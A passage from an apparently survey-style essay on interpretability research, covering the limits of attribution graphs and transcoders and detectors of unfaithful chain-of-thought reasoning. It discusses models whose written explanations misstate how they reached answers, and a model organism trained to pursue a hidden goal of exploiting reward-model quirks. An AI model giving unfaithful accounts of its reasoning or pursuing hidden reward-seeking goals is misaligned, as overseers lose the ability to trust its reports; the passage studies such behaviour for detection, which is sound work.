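This account fits the addition case well, but it is a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't train models in different ways to see whether the gap grew or shrank. Others could test its prediction that explanations are least reliable where models and people use different methods. Mental arithmetic is probably such a case, since a person adding 36 and 59 can't easily look up "something near 36 plus something near 60" while working out the last digit.

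A correct explanation is not necessarily evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that solves a problem the way people do can explain itself correctly just by repeating what people say. To test for self-knowledge, researchers need cases where the usual human explanation would be wrong, or where they have changed the model's internal state themselves and can check whether its report changes too, as in experiments on introspection.

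## What an attribution graph leaves out or gets wrong

The case against Haiku's account of carrying the 1 rests on an attribution graph that contains a different method. Getting from such a graph to a conclusion about the model takes an argument with several premises:

1. The graph contains a path P from the prompt to the output.
2. The labels on P describe what its features do.
3. The original model takes the same steps as the replacement model in which researchers found P.
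4. Nothing missing from the graph made much difference to the output.
5. Therefore, the model reached its output by P, and by nothing else that mattered.

Anyone with the model and the transcoder can easily check that the path exists by computing the graph again. The other premises have all failed in documented cases, some in language models and some in toy networks built for the purpose.

### Why the model looked where it did

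The original graphs hold attention fixed, so they sometimes omit exactly what we want to explain. When Haiku was given three dates for the end of the Second World War, it only had to pick one, and the graph doesn't explain why it picked 1945. In the cosine problem, the graph doesn't explain why Haiku used the user's suggestion at all.

Ameisen and colleagues describe an even simpler failure. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". As expected, the graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the second, but it doesn't show how the model found the right word to copy. Researchers had already explained how much smaller transformers do this: an attention head attends to the word that followed the previous occurrence of the current word. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method could count as a step backwards here, and that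 in many cases fixed attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

The later method for tracing attention recovers some of this. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible for "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle features from these heads' input, Haiku produced generic aunt names instead.

To get this effect, they had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. When they held the attention of all the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. In any test that changes one part of a model, other parts may compensate in this way.

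Researchers still lack tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token, according to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026). The paper proposes splitting the joint query-key space into a few interpretable components.

### Errors and silent features

Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for an office macro that searches for passwords, scrambling the letters and capitalization of the request. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active where its reply began. But almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

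The transcoder had presumably seen little text like this in training, so it reproduced the model's activations badly. This is a problem because strange inputs are often the ones investigators most need to explain. The average completeness and replacement scores are of little help in judging graphs for such inputs, since Ameisen and colleagues computed them on 260 short snippets of ordinary text.

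Those scores describe the graph, but most readers see only a diagram with a handful of boxes, which Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score. These diagrams often leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an idea of how much simplifying can lose. In earlier work on circuits built from features, the small circuits that researchers actually interpreted scored only 0.21 for faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit preserves the behaviour when everything outside it is set to its average value.

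A graph also shows only active features, although an inactive feature can matter just as much. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the standard graph has no node for them. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same mechanism can produce a false answer. When asked for a paper by a researcher whose name was familiar, Haiku named one that the researcher hadn't written, apparently because the familiar name had suppressed the "can't answer" features.

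One remedy is to compare prompts. Lindsey and colleagues compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", looking at features that were active for at least one of them. This works well when the investigator knows what to vary. A planted hint is an obvious choice, since the same question can be asked with and without it. If the professor's opinion worked by suppressing a feature that represents doubt, the graph for the hinted question alone wouldn't show this, but comparing the two prompts would. Without a hypothesis, the investigator has tens of millions of inactive features to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for those that become active when a single other feature is removed, but they present this only as an idea.

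### What a label can hide

Arithmetic is the best case for labelling, because researchers can plot a feature's response to every sum. But Ameisen and colleagues still made many mistakes when they labelled arithmetic features from example texts alone. They mislabelled the feature for 6 + 9 as one for sums ending in 5, because of what followed it in the examples. With that label, the graph would have wrongly shown the model as already having the result when it had only the two digits. They also struggled to tell apart features that respond to rough sizes at different scales. They point out that the problem must be much worse for dozens of slightly different refusal features, for which no complete plot is possible.

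Even a good label may describe something that no single feature represents. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs "during". Larger transcoders reconstruct the activations more accurately, but their features are more specialised.

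This splitting makes it hard to compare prompts, because a model could use the same mechanism on two questions while the two graphs share no features. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature doesn't respond to some of the cases it should cover because more specific features respond instead. A feature for US cities, for example, may not respond to New York and Los Angeles. Someone who relied on that feature would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented New York as a US city.

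Researchers deal with splitting by grouping related features by hand, and the groups can contain odd members. The group for Michael Jordan, for example, includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". That may be harmless in a sentence about basketball, but the person who judges it harmless already has an interpretation of the graph.

### The right output by the wrong steps

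A replacement model may lack mechanistic faithfulness even when its outputs are right, because it can compute them by a different method from the original model's, just as two programs can sort the same list in different ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that checking whether a transcoder's outputs match the original's is a behavioural test, with the limits of all such tests. This criticism is slightly unfair to cross-layer transcoders, which have to reproduce what every MLP block computes and not only the final answer. That leaves less room for a different method, but doesn't rule one out.

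Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a very simple example. The network to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each output depends on one input and nothing else. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly this, with one feature for positive values and one for negative values of each number. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

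$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The feature detects $p$ and outputs $p$. This is correct because the absolute value of $p$ is $p$, but the original network has no special mechanism for this point. The sparsity penalty led the transcoder to memorise it, because memorising the point takes one active feature while computing the three absolute values takes three.

One can detect the difference by changing an input slightly. If the first number in $p$ rises a little, only the first output of the original network changes. With the memorised feature, all three outputs change together. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, which are the tables of how much each output changes with each input:

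$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

The memorised feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were slightly off. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match the Jacobian perfectly, since superposition probably adds small effects to the Jacobian that nobody needs to explain.

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out a model's intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy model that computes with true and false values, where the correct steps were known. The transcoders could rewrite a circuit with several steps as a sum of one-step circuits and still match the model's behaviour. The design seems to make this likely, because a feature that can write to every later layer can supply the final result directly, and each intermediate feature adds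 to the sparsity penalty.

This casts some doubt on the Dallas graph, which contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the route through Texas. The direct path may be a real shortcut in Haiku or the transcoder's compressed version of the two-step route. Swapping in California supports the route through Texas, but the published interventions don't isolate the direct path. If the direct path is an artefact, an explanation that mentions only Texas isn't incomplete for omitting it.

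#### How far the two models diverge

Ameisen and colleagues measured this divergence in their 18-layer model. They made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model, then compared the effects on later activations. If $\delta$ is the effect in the original and $\hat\delta$ the effect in the replacement, two natural measures are

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{\delta \cdot \hat\delta}{\|\delta\|\,\|\hat\delta\|} \qquad \text{normalised error} = \frac{\|\delta - \hat\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

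The similarity compares only the direction of the effects, and is 1 when they match perfectly. The error also counts differences in size, and is 0 for a perfect match. One layer after the change, the similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. With a similarity of 0.8, the smallest possible error is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of the error at this point comes from differences in direction between the two models' effects.

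The errors compound from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects diverge especially badly. The researchers suspect this happens because the replacement model holds fixed the numbers that the original uses to rescale its vectors. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size.

These results are compatible with the rank correlation of 0.72 between influence in the graph and the effect of switching features off, although they look worse. The correlation measures the order of the effects and ignores their sign, and the researchers tested it by applying each change over a short range of layers. A high correlation therefore doesn't mean that the graph predicts how large an effect will be, or what happens ten layers later.

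The divergence doesn't mean that the case studies failed. When researchers replace Texas with California and the original model outputs "Sacramento", they have confirmed a coarse prediction on the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues think their descriptions may be accurate at about this coarse level, but the graphs also imply much finer predictions that nobody has confirmed.

According to Neuronpedia, several groups, including EleutherAI and Goodfire, have written their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Those findings are therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one company's code, but the worry about flattened circuits remains, because a bias built into cross-layer transcoders would show up in every laboratory that used them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the fidelity of such proxies as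 an open problem.

One response is to stop using proxies. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training does nothing to tie later explanations to the computation. Their company, Guide Labs, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that passes its final activations through a layer of labelled concepts. Each output token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the concepts and an unlabelled remainder. They report benchmark results within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. However, the explanation is exact only for this last step. An ordinary transformer still determines which concepts apply, and the sum doesn't explain how.

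### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for interpreting AI models return a plausible explanation even when researchers apply them to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Sparse autoencoders are one example. Heap and colleagues used them on transformers with random weights and found apparently interpretable features. An interpretable feature is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the model learned a concept in training.

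The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on randomised networks as well, and to ask whether the real result stands out. Suppose $T$ is the score for the trained model and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores for $B$ randomised ones. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper applied this test to linear probes, using 100 randomised networks in each of three experiments:

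- **Sentiment of film reviews.** Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did far better than chance. None did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the randomised networks.
- **Locations of places.** In the final layers of a small model called Pythia, probes predicted coordinates clearly better than in the randomised versions.

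A random network can do well because the words carry a lot of the information, and random layers preserve much of it. "Wonderful" indicates a good review whether or not the model has computed anything. The third experiment shows that the test doesn't reject every finding.

None of these experiments used attribution graphs, and applying the full test to such graphs would take a lot of compute. A transcoder trained on one network won't fit another with random weights, so each randomised network would need its own. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a small Gemma transcoder takes 210 hours on a high-end chip, so training twenty would take 4,200 hours. A control that needs less compute would be to repeat an intervention with randomly chosen features of similar strength.

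How much the criticism matters depends on the claim. An attractive path through well-labelled features could well be a false positive if nobody has tested it. The experiments that swap one state for another are much harder to dismiss, because a network with random weights could not name the right capital.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Tests on randomised networks reveal explanations that fit even when there is nothing to explain. A trained network can also have several incompatible explanations that all fit.

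*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. An investigator proposes a circuit, sets every unit outside it to 0, and checks whether the output is still right.

| Proposed circuit | Ordinary inputs | With A forced to 1 | With B forced to 1 |
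|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Correct | Correct | Wrong when X is 0 |
| B alone | Correct | Wrong when X is 0 | Correct |
| A and B | Correct | Correct | Correct |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits match the network's output perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation makes things worse, because it rules out the only correct circuit and doesn't distinguish between the other two. Forcing each unit to 1 shows which circuit is correct. Switching each unit off also works if the investigator compares the result with each circuit's prediction. For example, if X is 1 and A is set to 0, the network still outputs 1, while the circuit with A alone predicts 0. But an investigator who checks only whether the output changes will wrongly think A did nothing, because B keeps the output at 1.

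According to the same paper, Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even after they required the circuits to be accurate and minimal. Attribution graphs are less exposed to this problem than methods that look for the smallest sufficient circuit, because they keep parallel paths. But pruning removes the weaker paths, and a person then chooses which of the remaining paths to draw.

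A weak path in an attribution graph can still decide the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model organism trained to produce answers that get high scores from reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One invented quirk of these reward models was that they gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. When asked to name the best soup ingredient in one word, the model organism answered "Chocolate".

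In the graph, features for the reward models' quirks contributed only weakly to this answer, and several stronger paths ran through ordinary cooking features. Yet when the researchers reversed the quirk features, the answer changed to "vegetables". Anyone who looked only at the strongest paths would have missed the hidden goal's influence. Reversing the features is a stronger change than switching them off, though, so the result doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without them.

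Richer interventions are the best way to address this ambiguity. The investigator knows which ones to try in the toy network, but finding them is an unsolved problem in a language model, where a backup path may be active only in some contexts.

### Tests that change what they measure

Most of the evidence so far comes from interventions, and it depends on the assumption that interfering with a model doesn't change how it works. That assumption may be wrong. *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study by Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), reports a case in which intervening does seem to change how the model works.

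Researchers gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B three-digit sums to work out step by step. For 111 + 435, the model's written reasoning includes "111 + 400 = 511" and then "511 + 30 = 541". The researchers then changed a number in one step, for example turning the second 511 into 611. If the model computes that step from the written numbers, it should now write 641.

At this step, the model followed the altered number only 21.1% of the time. It usually wrote the original result, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the written numbers. But when the researchers repeated the test with the attention patterns held fixed, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. They took these patterns from 20 other, unaltered sums, so that the model had to move information around as it normally does.

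Holding attention fixed can't explain this by itself, because the figure was 14.7% when the patterns came from sums with an altered number. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model detects the inconsistency and shifts its attention away from the bad number. This account also fits the finding that changes to the activations in layers 5 to 19 often altered the result, while earlier and later changes mostly didn't. The model can apparently still react to an early change, and has already computed its answer by the last layers.

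So the ordinary test probably underestimates how much the model relies on its written steps when nobody interferes. The size of the gap may not generalise, because it comes from one step of one simple task, and the effect was smaller at most other steps.

Interventions based on attribution graphs also hold attention fixed at the values recorded on the unaltered prompt. Given this result, that seems a sensible way to find out what the model used on that prompt, because it keeps the model from compensating for the intervention. But a successful intervention may then overstate how much the answer would change if the model could compensate. Running each test with and without fixed attention would show how much this matters in a given case.

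### One token at a time

Lindsey and colleagues drew their published cases from the quarter or so of prompts where the graphs gave them satisfying insight. Prompts where the important computation happens in attention, or where the text is unusual, are likely to be among the failures. The published cases therefore can't show how often a graph would reveal that an explanation is false.

Attribution graphs are also hard to use on long outputs. If a trained person spends an hour or two on each token's graph, a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours. Automatic labels and features for whole turns reduce the work but lose detail.

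Tracing only the final answer wouldn't solve this, because a graph stops at the tokens the model has read, including those it wrote itself. If someone had traced only the last step of the cosine problem, where Haiku multiplies 0.8 by 5, the graph might well have led back to the "0.8" and the "5" in Haiku's own text and looked like honest multiplication. The backward reasoning happened earlier, when Haiku chose the digit 8, so an investigator would have to trace that token to see it.

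### Refuting an explanation and confirming one

These gaps weaken some conclusions much more than others. Suppose a model's explanation is that the professor's opinion played no part in its answer. A single path from the professor's words to the answer, confirmed by intervention on the original model, would refute this, whatever else the graph left out. To confirm the explanation, an investigator would have to rule out every such path, and a graph that shows none could still have missed one that ran through attention, error nodes, silent features, mislabelled features or an earlier token.

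A path can refute an explanation only if the two conflict. Finding a shortcut from Dallas to Austin would refute "I used only the state", but not "I worked out that the state was Texas", because a model can use both routes.

Graphs can also support an explanation's claim that something happened. For example, the features for the square root of 64 are evidence that Haiku took that root, as it said it did, but not that the text includes every factor behind its answer.

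Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose there is an even chance that a hint influenced an answer without being acknowledged. Suppose an investigation finds such an influence a quarter of the time when it exists, and wrongly reports one in 1% of the cases where it doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{influence} \mid \text{found}) = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.01} \approx 96\%$$

$$P(\text{influence} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.99} \approx 43\%$$

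A positive result nearly settles the question, but a negative one lowers the estimate only from 50% to 43%. No one has measured the real rates, but Lindsey and colleagues judge their own methods similarly, writing that a failure to find problems would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking a model safe.

A circuit missing from an attribution graph may still exist in the model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traced models of four sizes and concluded that the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, lacked what it calls extractive circuits. To rule out a fault in the transcoder, it notes that the replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens in its tests. That figure is high, but it measures only agreement about outputs, so a transcoder that had replaced the circuit with a shorter route to the same tokens would have scored just as well.

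## Automatic detection of unfaithful reasoning from internal evidence

Reading attribution graphs by hand is too slow for checking large numbers of answers. Software could do more of this work if unfaithful reasoning produced a pattern in the activations or the graph that recurred across prompts. Several research groups have looked for such a pattern. Most of them take reasoning texts already labeled, for example as "faithful" or "unfaithful", train a classifier on a model's internal data for some of the texts, and test it on the rest.

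Researchers often evaluate such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random positive example (say, an unfaithful text) than to a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

### Errors in the shape of a graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, describe Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which trains a classifier on the shape of attribution graphs. It predicts whether a reasoning step is correct, not whether it is faithful. In one of their examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)), which equals 147:

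1. Llama correctly wrote that 5 + 9 = 14. It should then have added 7, but its second step was 7 * 14 = 98.
2. The software replaced Llama's MLP blocks with transcoders and built an attribution graph at the last token of this step.
3. It pruned the graph to the parts that carry about 80% of the influence and reduced it to a list of statistics. These include the number of active features, their average and maximum activation, how densely the nodes are connected, and how confident the model is about the next token.
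4. A classifier made of many small decision trees turned these statistics into a score. It flagged the step as wrong, largely because a feature in a late layer was unusually active.
5. The researchers looked up this feature, which is in the last layer and is associated with multiplication. They reran Llama up to the same point with the feature set to zero. This time it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to get 147.

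The classifier uses only the statistics, not what any feature represents, so people identified the problem as premature multiplication. A last-layer feature also acts almost directly on the next word, so suppressing it shows that Llama could have continued better, but not why it multiplied instead.

The example also shows how correctness and faithfulness differ. Llama wrote that it was multiplying, and a multiplication feature was active, so the text may well describe its mistake faithfully. Haiku's arithmetic is right, but its account of carrying the 1 is false. A perfect version of CRV would flag Llama's step but not Haiku's.

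Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and the grade-school problems in GSM8K. For the first two, a larger Llama model and a program separately checked every step, and the researchers kept only the steps on which both agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the Llama model alone. The table gives the AUROC for detecting incorrect steps.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
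|---|---|---|---|
| Best method using only the model's output probabilities | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| CRV, trained on the same task | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| CRV, trained on one other task (best result) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

CRV was clearly the best method on each task it had trained on, but it lost much of its advantage on other tasks. The signature of an error apparently depends on the task. A classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and GSM8K, but not on Boolean expressions.

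Even the arithmetic result would be hard to use in practice, because only 1.2% of the steps were wrong. At the setting that catches 95% of errors, CRV also flags 37% of correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch about 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms.

It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from the faulty computation itself. The graph is built at the last token of a step, so it traces what Llama predicts after writing the error. When the researchers built the graph just before the step instead, the arithmetic score fell from 0.92 to 0.86, so some of the signal may come from how Llama processes the written error.

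*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences when Llama 3 8B answered questions from retrieved documents. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and spread influence over more tokens than graphs for wrong answers, which were shallower and concentrated influence on a few hubs. The labels again recorded correctness, as judged by a Gemini model.

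### Comparing a trace with the written reasoning

Researchers need examples of unfaithful reasoning to detect it, and several groups take theirs from *FaithCoT-Bench*. It contains over 1,000 chains of thought by four models on questions in logic, general knowledge, maths and biology. Two specialists in language-model reasoning read the chains and judged which were faithful.

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) use these labels to train CIE-Scorer, which compares two representations of each sentence in a chain of thought.

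The "internal" representation comes from an attribution graph. Tracing every token would take too much memory, so the software selects a few tokens per sentence. It gives priority to tokens where the model's prediction was uncertain, and where substituting another word changes the rest of the sentence or what the model predicts next. It builds a small graph from these tokens, and a neural network compresses the graph into a vector. The "external" representation is the average of Llama's layer-15 activations over the sentence, passed through a small network that makes the two kinds of vector comparable.

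The software then makes two new graphs of the whole chain, one from each set of vectors. Their nodes are sentences. Edges connect each sentence to the next one, and also to later sentences with similar vectors. The unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two graphs:

$$s = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left[\alpha\,(A^{\text{ext}}_{ij} - A^{\text{int}}_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|x^{\text{ext}}_i - x^{\text{int}}_k\|^2\right] \pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

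Here $x$ is a sentence's vector, $A$ contains the edge strengths, $\pi$ matches sentences in one graph to sentences in the other, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The distance is large if matched sentences have different vectors or different connections.

Shen and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged chains that are labelled unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the detector flags. CIE-Scorer's F1 ranged from 61% to 80% across the four subjects. It beat the best of 11 other methods in every subject, by only 1.4 to 4.2 percentage points. The benchmark has at most about 100 chains per model in each subject, and only about 40 in biology, so leads this small could easily be due to chance. CRV, retrained on the faithfulness labels, scored 67% on general knowledge and 63% on maths, and ran out of memory on the other two subjects.

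A large distance doesn't prove that the text and the computation diverge, because training determines what the distance measures. If $y$ is 1 for a chain labelled unfaithful and 0 otherwise, training minimises

$$(1 - y)\,s + y\,\max(0,\; m - s)$$

This pulls the two graphs together for chains that the annotators called faithful and pushes them at least $m$ apart for the others. The network could do this using any internal difference between the two groups of chains, including one that reflects how hard the questions were. The "external" graph also consists of activations, so the comparison doesn't include the text itself.

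One result does suggest that the distance measures something more specific. Chains labelled as justifying a predetermined answer mostly had mismatched sentence vectors (a correlation of 0.58, against 0.22 for mismatched connections). Chains labelled as having logical gaps mostly had mismatched connections (0.61, against 0.24 for sentence vectors). The training objective used only the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful", so it didn't force this split.

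### Internal states read as words

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called VERITAS, which relies on a set of directions known as J-space. Pushing the activation at one layer, such as layer 15, slightly in some direction affects the remaining layers and makes some words a little more likely, either at this token or later. For each word and each layer, J-space contains the direction that most increases the model's tendency to write that word. When an activation points in the "check" direction, the model is therefore more likely to write "check", though it may never do so.

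To find these directions, the researchers calculate how the activation $h$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final-layer activations at that token and all later ones, and average the result over ordinary text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying this by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction per word. Unlike sparse-autoencoder features, these directions don't need to be labeled, because each already corresponds to a word.

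VERITAS compares chains of reasoning by layer and by position in the text. The researchers took pairs of chains on the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and divided each chain into five parts. For every layer and part, they found the words whose directions best matched the difference between the faithful and unfaithful chains. For a new chain, the software measures where its activations align with these words, which ones they align with, and how the alignment changes from one layer or part to the next. A linear classifier then combines these measurements. On one dataset, alignment in Qwen3-4B peaked around layers 22 and 23 for faithful chains and near layer 17 for unfaithful ones.

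The researchers tested VERITAS on FaithCoT-Bench and on BonaFide, a set of 1,016 chains in which the model followed a misleading hint. A BonaFide chain counts as faithful if it states that the answer relies on the hint. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing gives 0.5. VERITAS averaged 0.75 with Qwen3 and 0.74 with Llama, while the strongest baselines averaged 0.66 and 0.64. It did best on BonaFide, with 0.85 and 0.88, and scored between 0.62 and 0.77 on the four FaithCoT-Bench subjects.

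But most of these chains were written by other models. The researchers fed each finished text to Qwen or Llama and recorded that model's activations as it processed the text. If GPT-4o-mini wrote a chain, Qwen's activations can show how Qwen processes the text, but not how GPT-4o-mini arrived at its answer. For those chains, VERITAS is therefore judging only the text. CIE-Scorer avoids this problem by tracing the same Llama model that generated the chains.

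### Moving and removing features

Two other studies avoid labels altogether and intervene on features instead.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, transferred features from runs with chain-of-thought prompts to runs without them. They used two small, old models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on GSM8K problems. In one condition the prompt began with three worked examples, and in the other it contained only the problem. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each condition, on activations from layer 2 at the last token. They then replaced selected feature values in the plain run with those from the run with examples:

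$$\Delta \log P = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{answer})$$

A positive value means the transferred features made the correct answer more likely. This happened in the larger model but not reliably in the smaller one. The effect wasn't limited to the features that differed most between conditions, and the researchers conclude that the useful information is widely distributed.

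They also conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in large enough models, which seems too strong. The activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the experiment shows that worked examples change the model's state in a useful way. It doesn't compare any written explanation with the computation behind it. The features were also hard to interpret. In the larger model, descriptions of the features poorly predicted when they would be active, scoring an average of 0.06 with worked examples and −0.01 without.

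In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question directly, then answer it again after writing a chain of thought. They use the same autoencoder for both runs so that a feature means the same thing in each. They find the features that are active at the answer in both runs, remove them from the direct run, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

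The experiments covered five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of maths, logic and science questions. The two runs generally shared many features, and removing these lowered the probability of the answer. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other features had almost no effect. The shared features were nearly as important as the same number of the most active features.

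However, the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of this effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with 50% expected by chance. A detector that only checks whether the same concepts appear in both places would therefore be poor at detecting whether those concepts matter. The chain of thought also didn't always mention the shared concepts that affected the answer.

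The intervention is a better test than overlap, but it can't establish that the written reasoning is faithful either. Suppose a model answers "Houston" because a professor suggested it, then writes an argument based on the city's history. "Houston" features would be active at the answer in both runs, and removing them would make "Houston" less likely. The reasoning would score well without mentioning the professor. The researchers also kept only questions that the model answered the same way with and without written reasoning, which excludes cases where writing it changed the answer.

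### Where the labels come from

None of the labels used to train these detectors came from the computation that produced the text. *FaithCoT-Bench* acknowledges that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, and uses visible signs of unfaithfulness instead. Skipped steps are the most common, making up 24% of the signs. The annotators agreed closely, which shows only that they read the texts in the same way.

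The annotators would probably have passed Haiku's account of carrying the 1, since it skips no steps and each one follows. A detector that correctly flagged the account would be scored as wrong for disagreeing with them. Training on such labels teaches a detector to reproduce the experts' judgments of texts, including their mistakes.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that the benchmark's labels are also closely tied to whether the answer is right. In the released data, 233 of the 340 chains labelled unfaithful (69%) led to wrong answers. (The counts in the benchmark's paper give 52%.) Ranking every wrong answer as more suspicious than every right one gave an AUROC of 0.70. This beat every automatic metric they tried, but it isn't a usable detector because it requires the answer key. Asking GPT-4o-mini to judge the text scored higher,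 at 0.78.

To see what the detectors pick up besides correctness, Angdembay and colleagues evaluated them separately on right and wrong answers. The GPT-4o-mini judge scored 0.83 on right answers and 0.68 on wrong ones. No metric did detectably better than chance on the wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful chains are. The CIE-Scorer and VERITAS papers don't report separate results for right and wrong answers, so some of those detectors' success may come from recognising errors.

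Planted hints offer a more objective label, because the experimenter knows what changed. But a detector trained on such cases may learn to recognise hints, or the kinds of question on which models follow them. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that a model got wrong, repeated them with a hint towards the correct answer, and kept the chains that switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. A probe given only the question could partly tell these cases from ordinary correct ones, with an AUROC of about 0.65. The labels were also noisy. The model got 59% of the same questions right when asked again without the hint, so some of the switches were probably luck.

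BonaFide has a more basic problem, because the text of a reasoning chain shows whether it admits to using a hint. "Provided" and "statement" were among the words that best distinguished its faithful chains, which is consistent with the detector simply detecting references to supplied material.

An easier way to get examples is to give a model the answer and tell it to write a justification. Angdembay and colleagues found that probes could distinguish these justifications from real solutions in all seven models they tried. But the same probes were no better than chance on the chains that people had labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on hint-driven chains did somewhat better. In Llama, they transferred to the human-labelled wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.62, but not to the right ones. In Qwen, probes trained on maths hints didn't transfer at all.

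Another model could also supply the labels, as in CRV. This is reasonable for labels of correctness, which a judge can often verify from the text. But Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness also applies to a model's labels, because a judge that sees only the explanation can assess only how plausible it is.

Scoring faithfulness by editing the reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Angdembay and colleagues tested a standard metric that rates a chain as more faithful if deleting its steps changes the answer more. It predicted the human labels worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.35. They suggest that a model able to solve a problem still reaches the answer when a step is deleted, so the metric rates its reasoning as unfaithful. The metric and the annotators disagree, but this result doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

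### Transfer to new tasks and models

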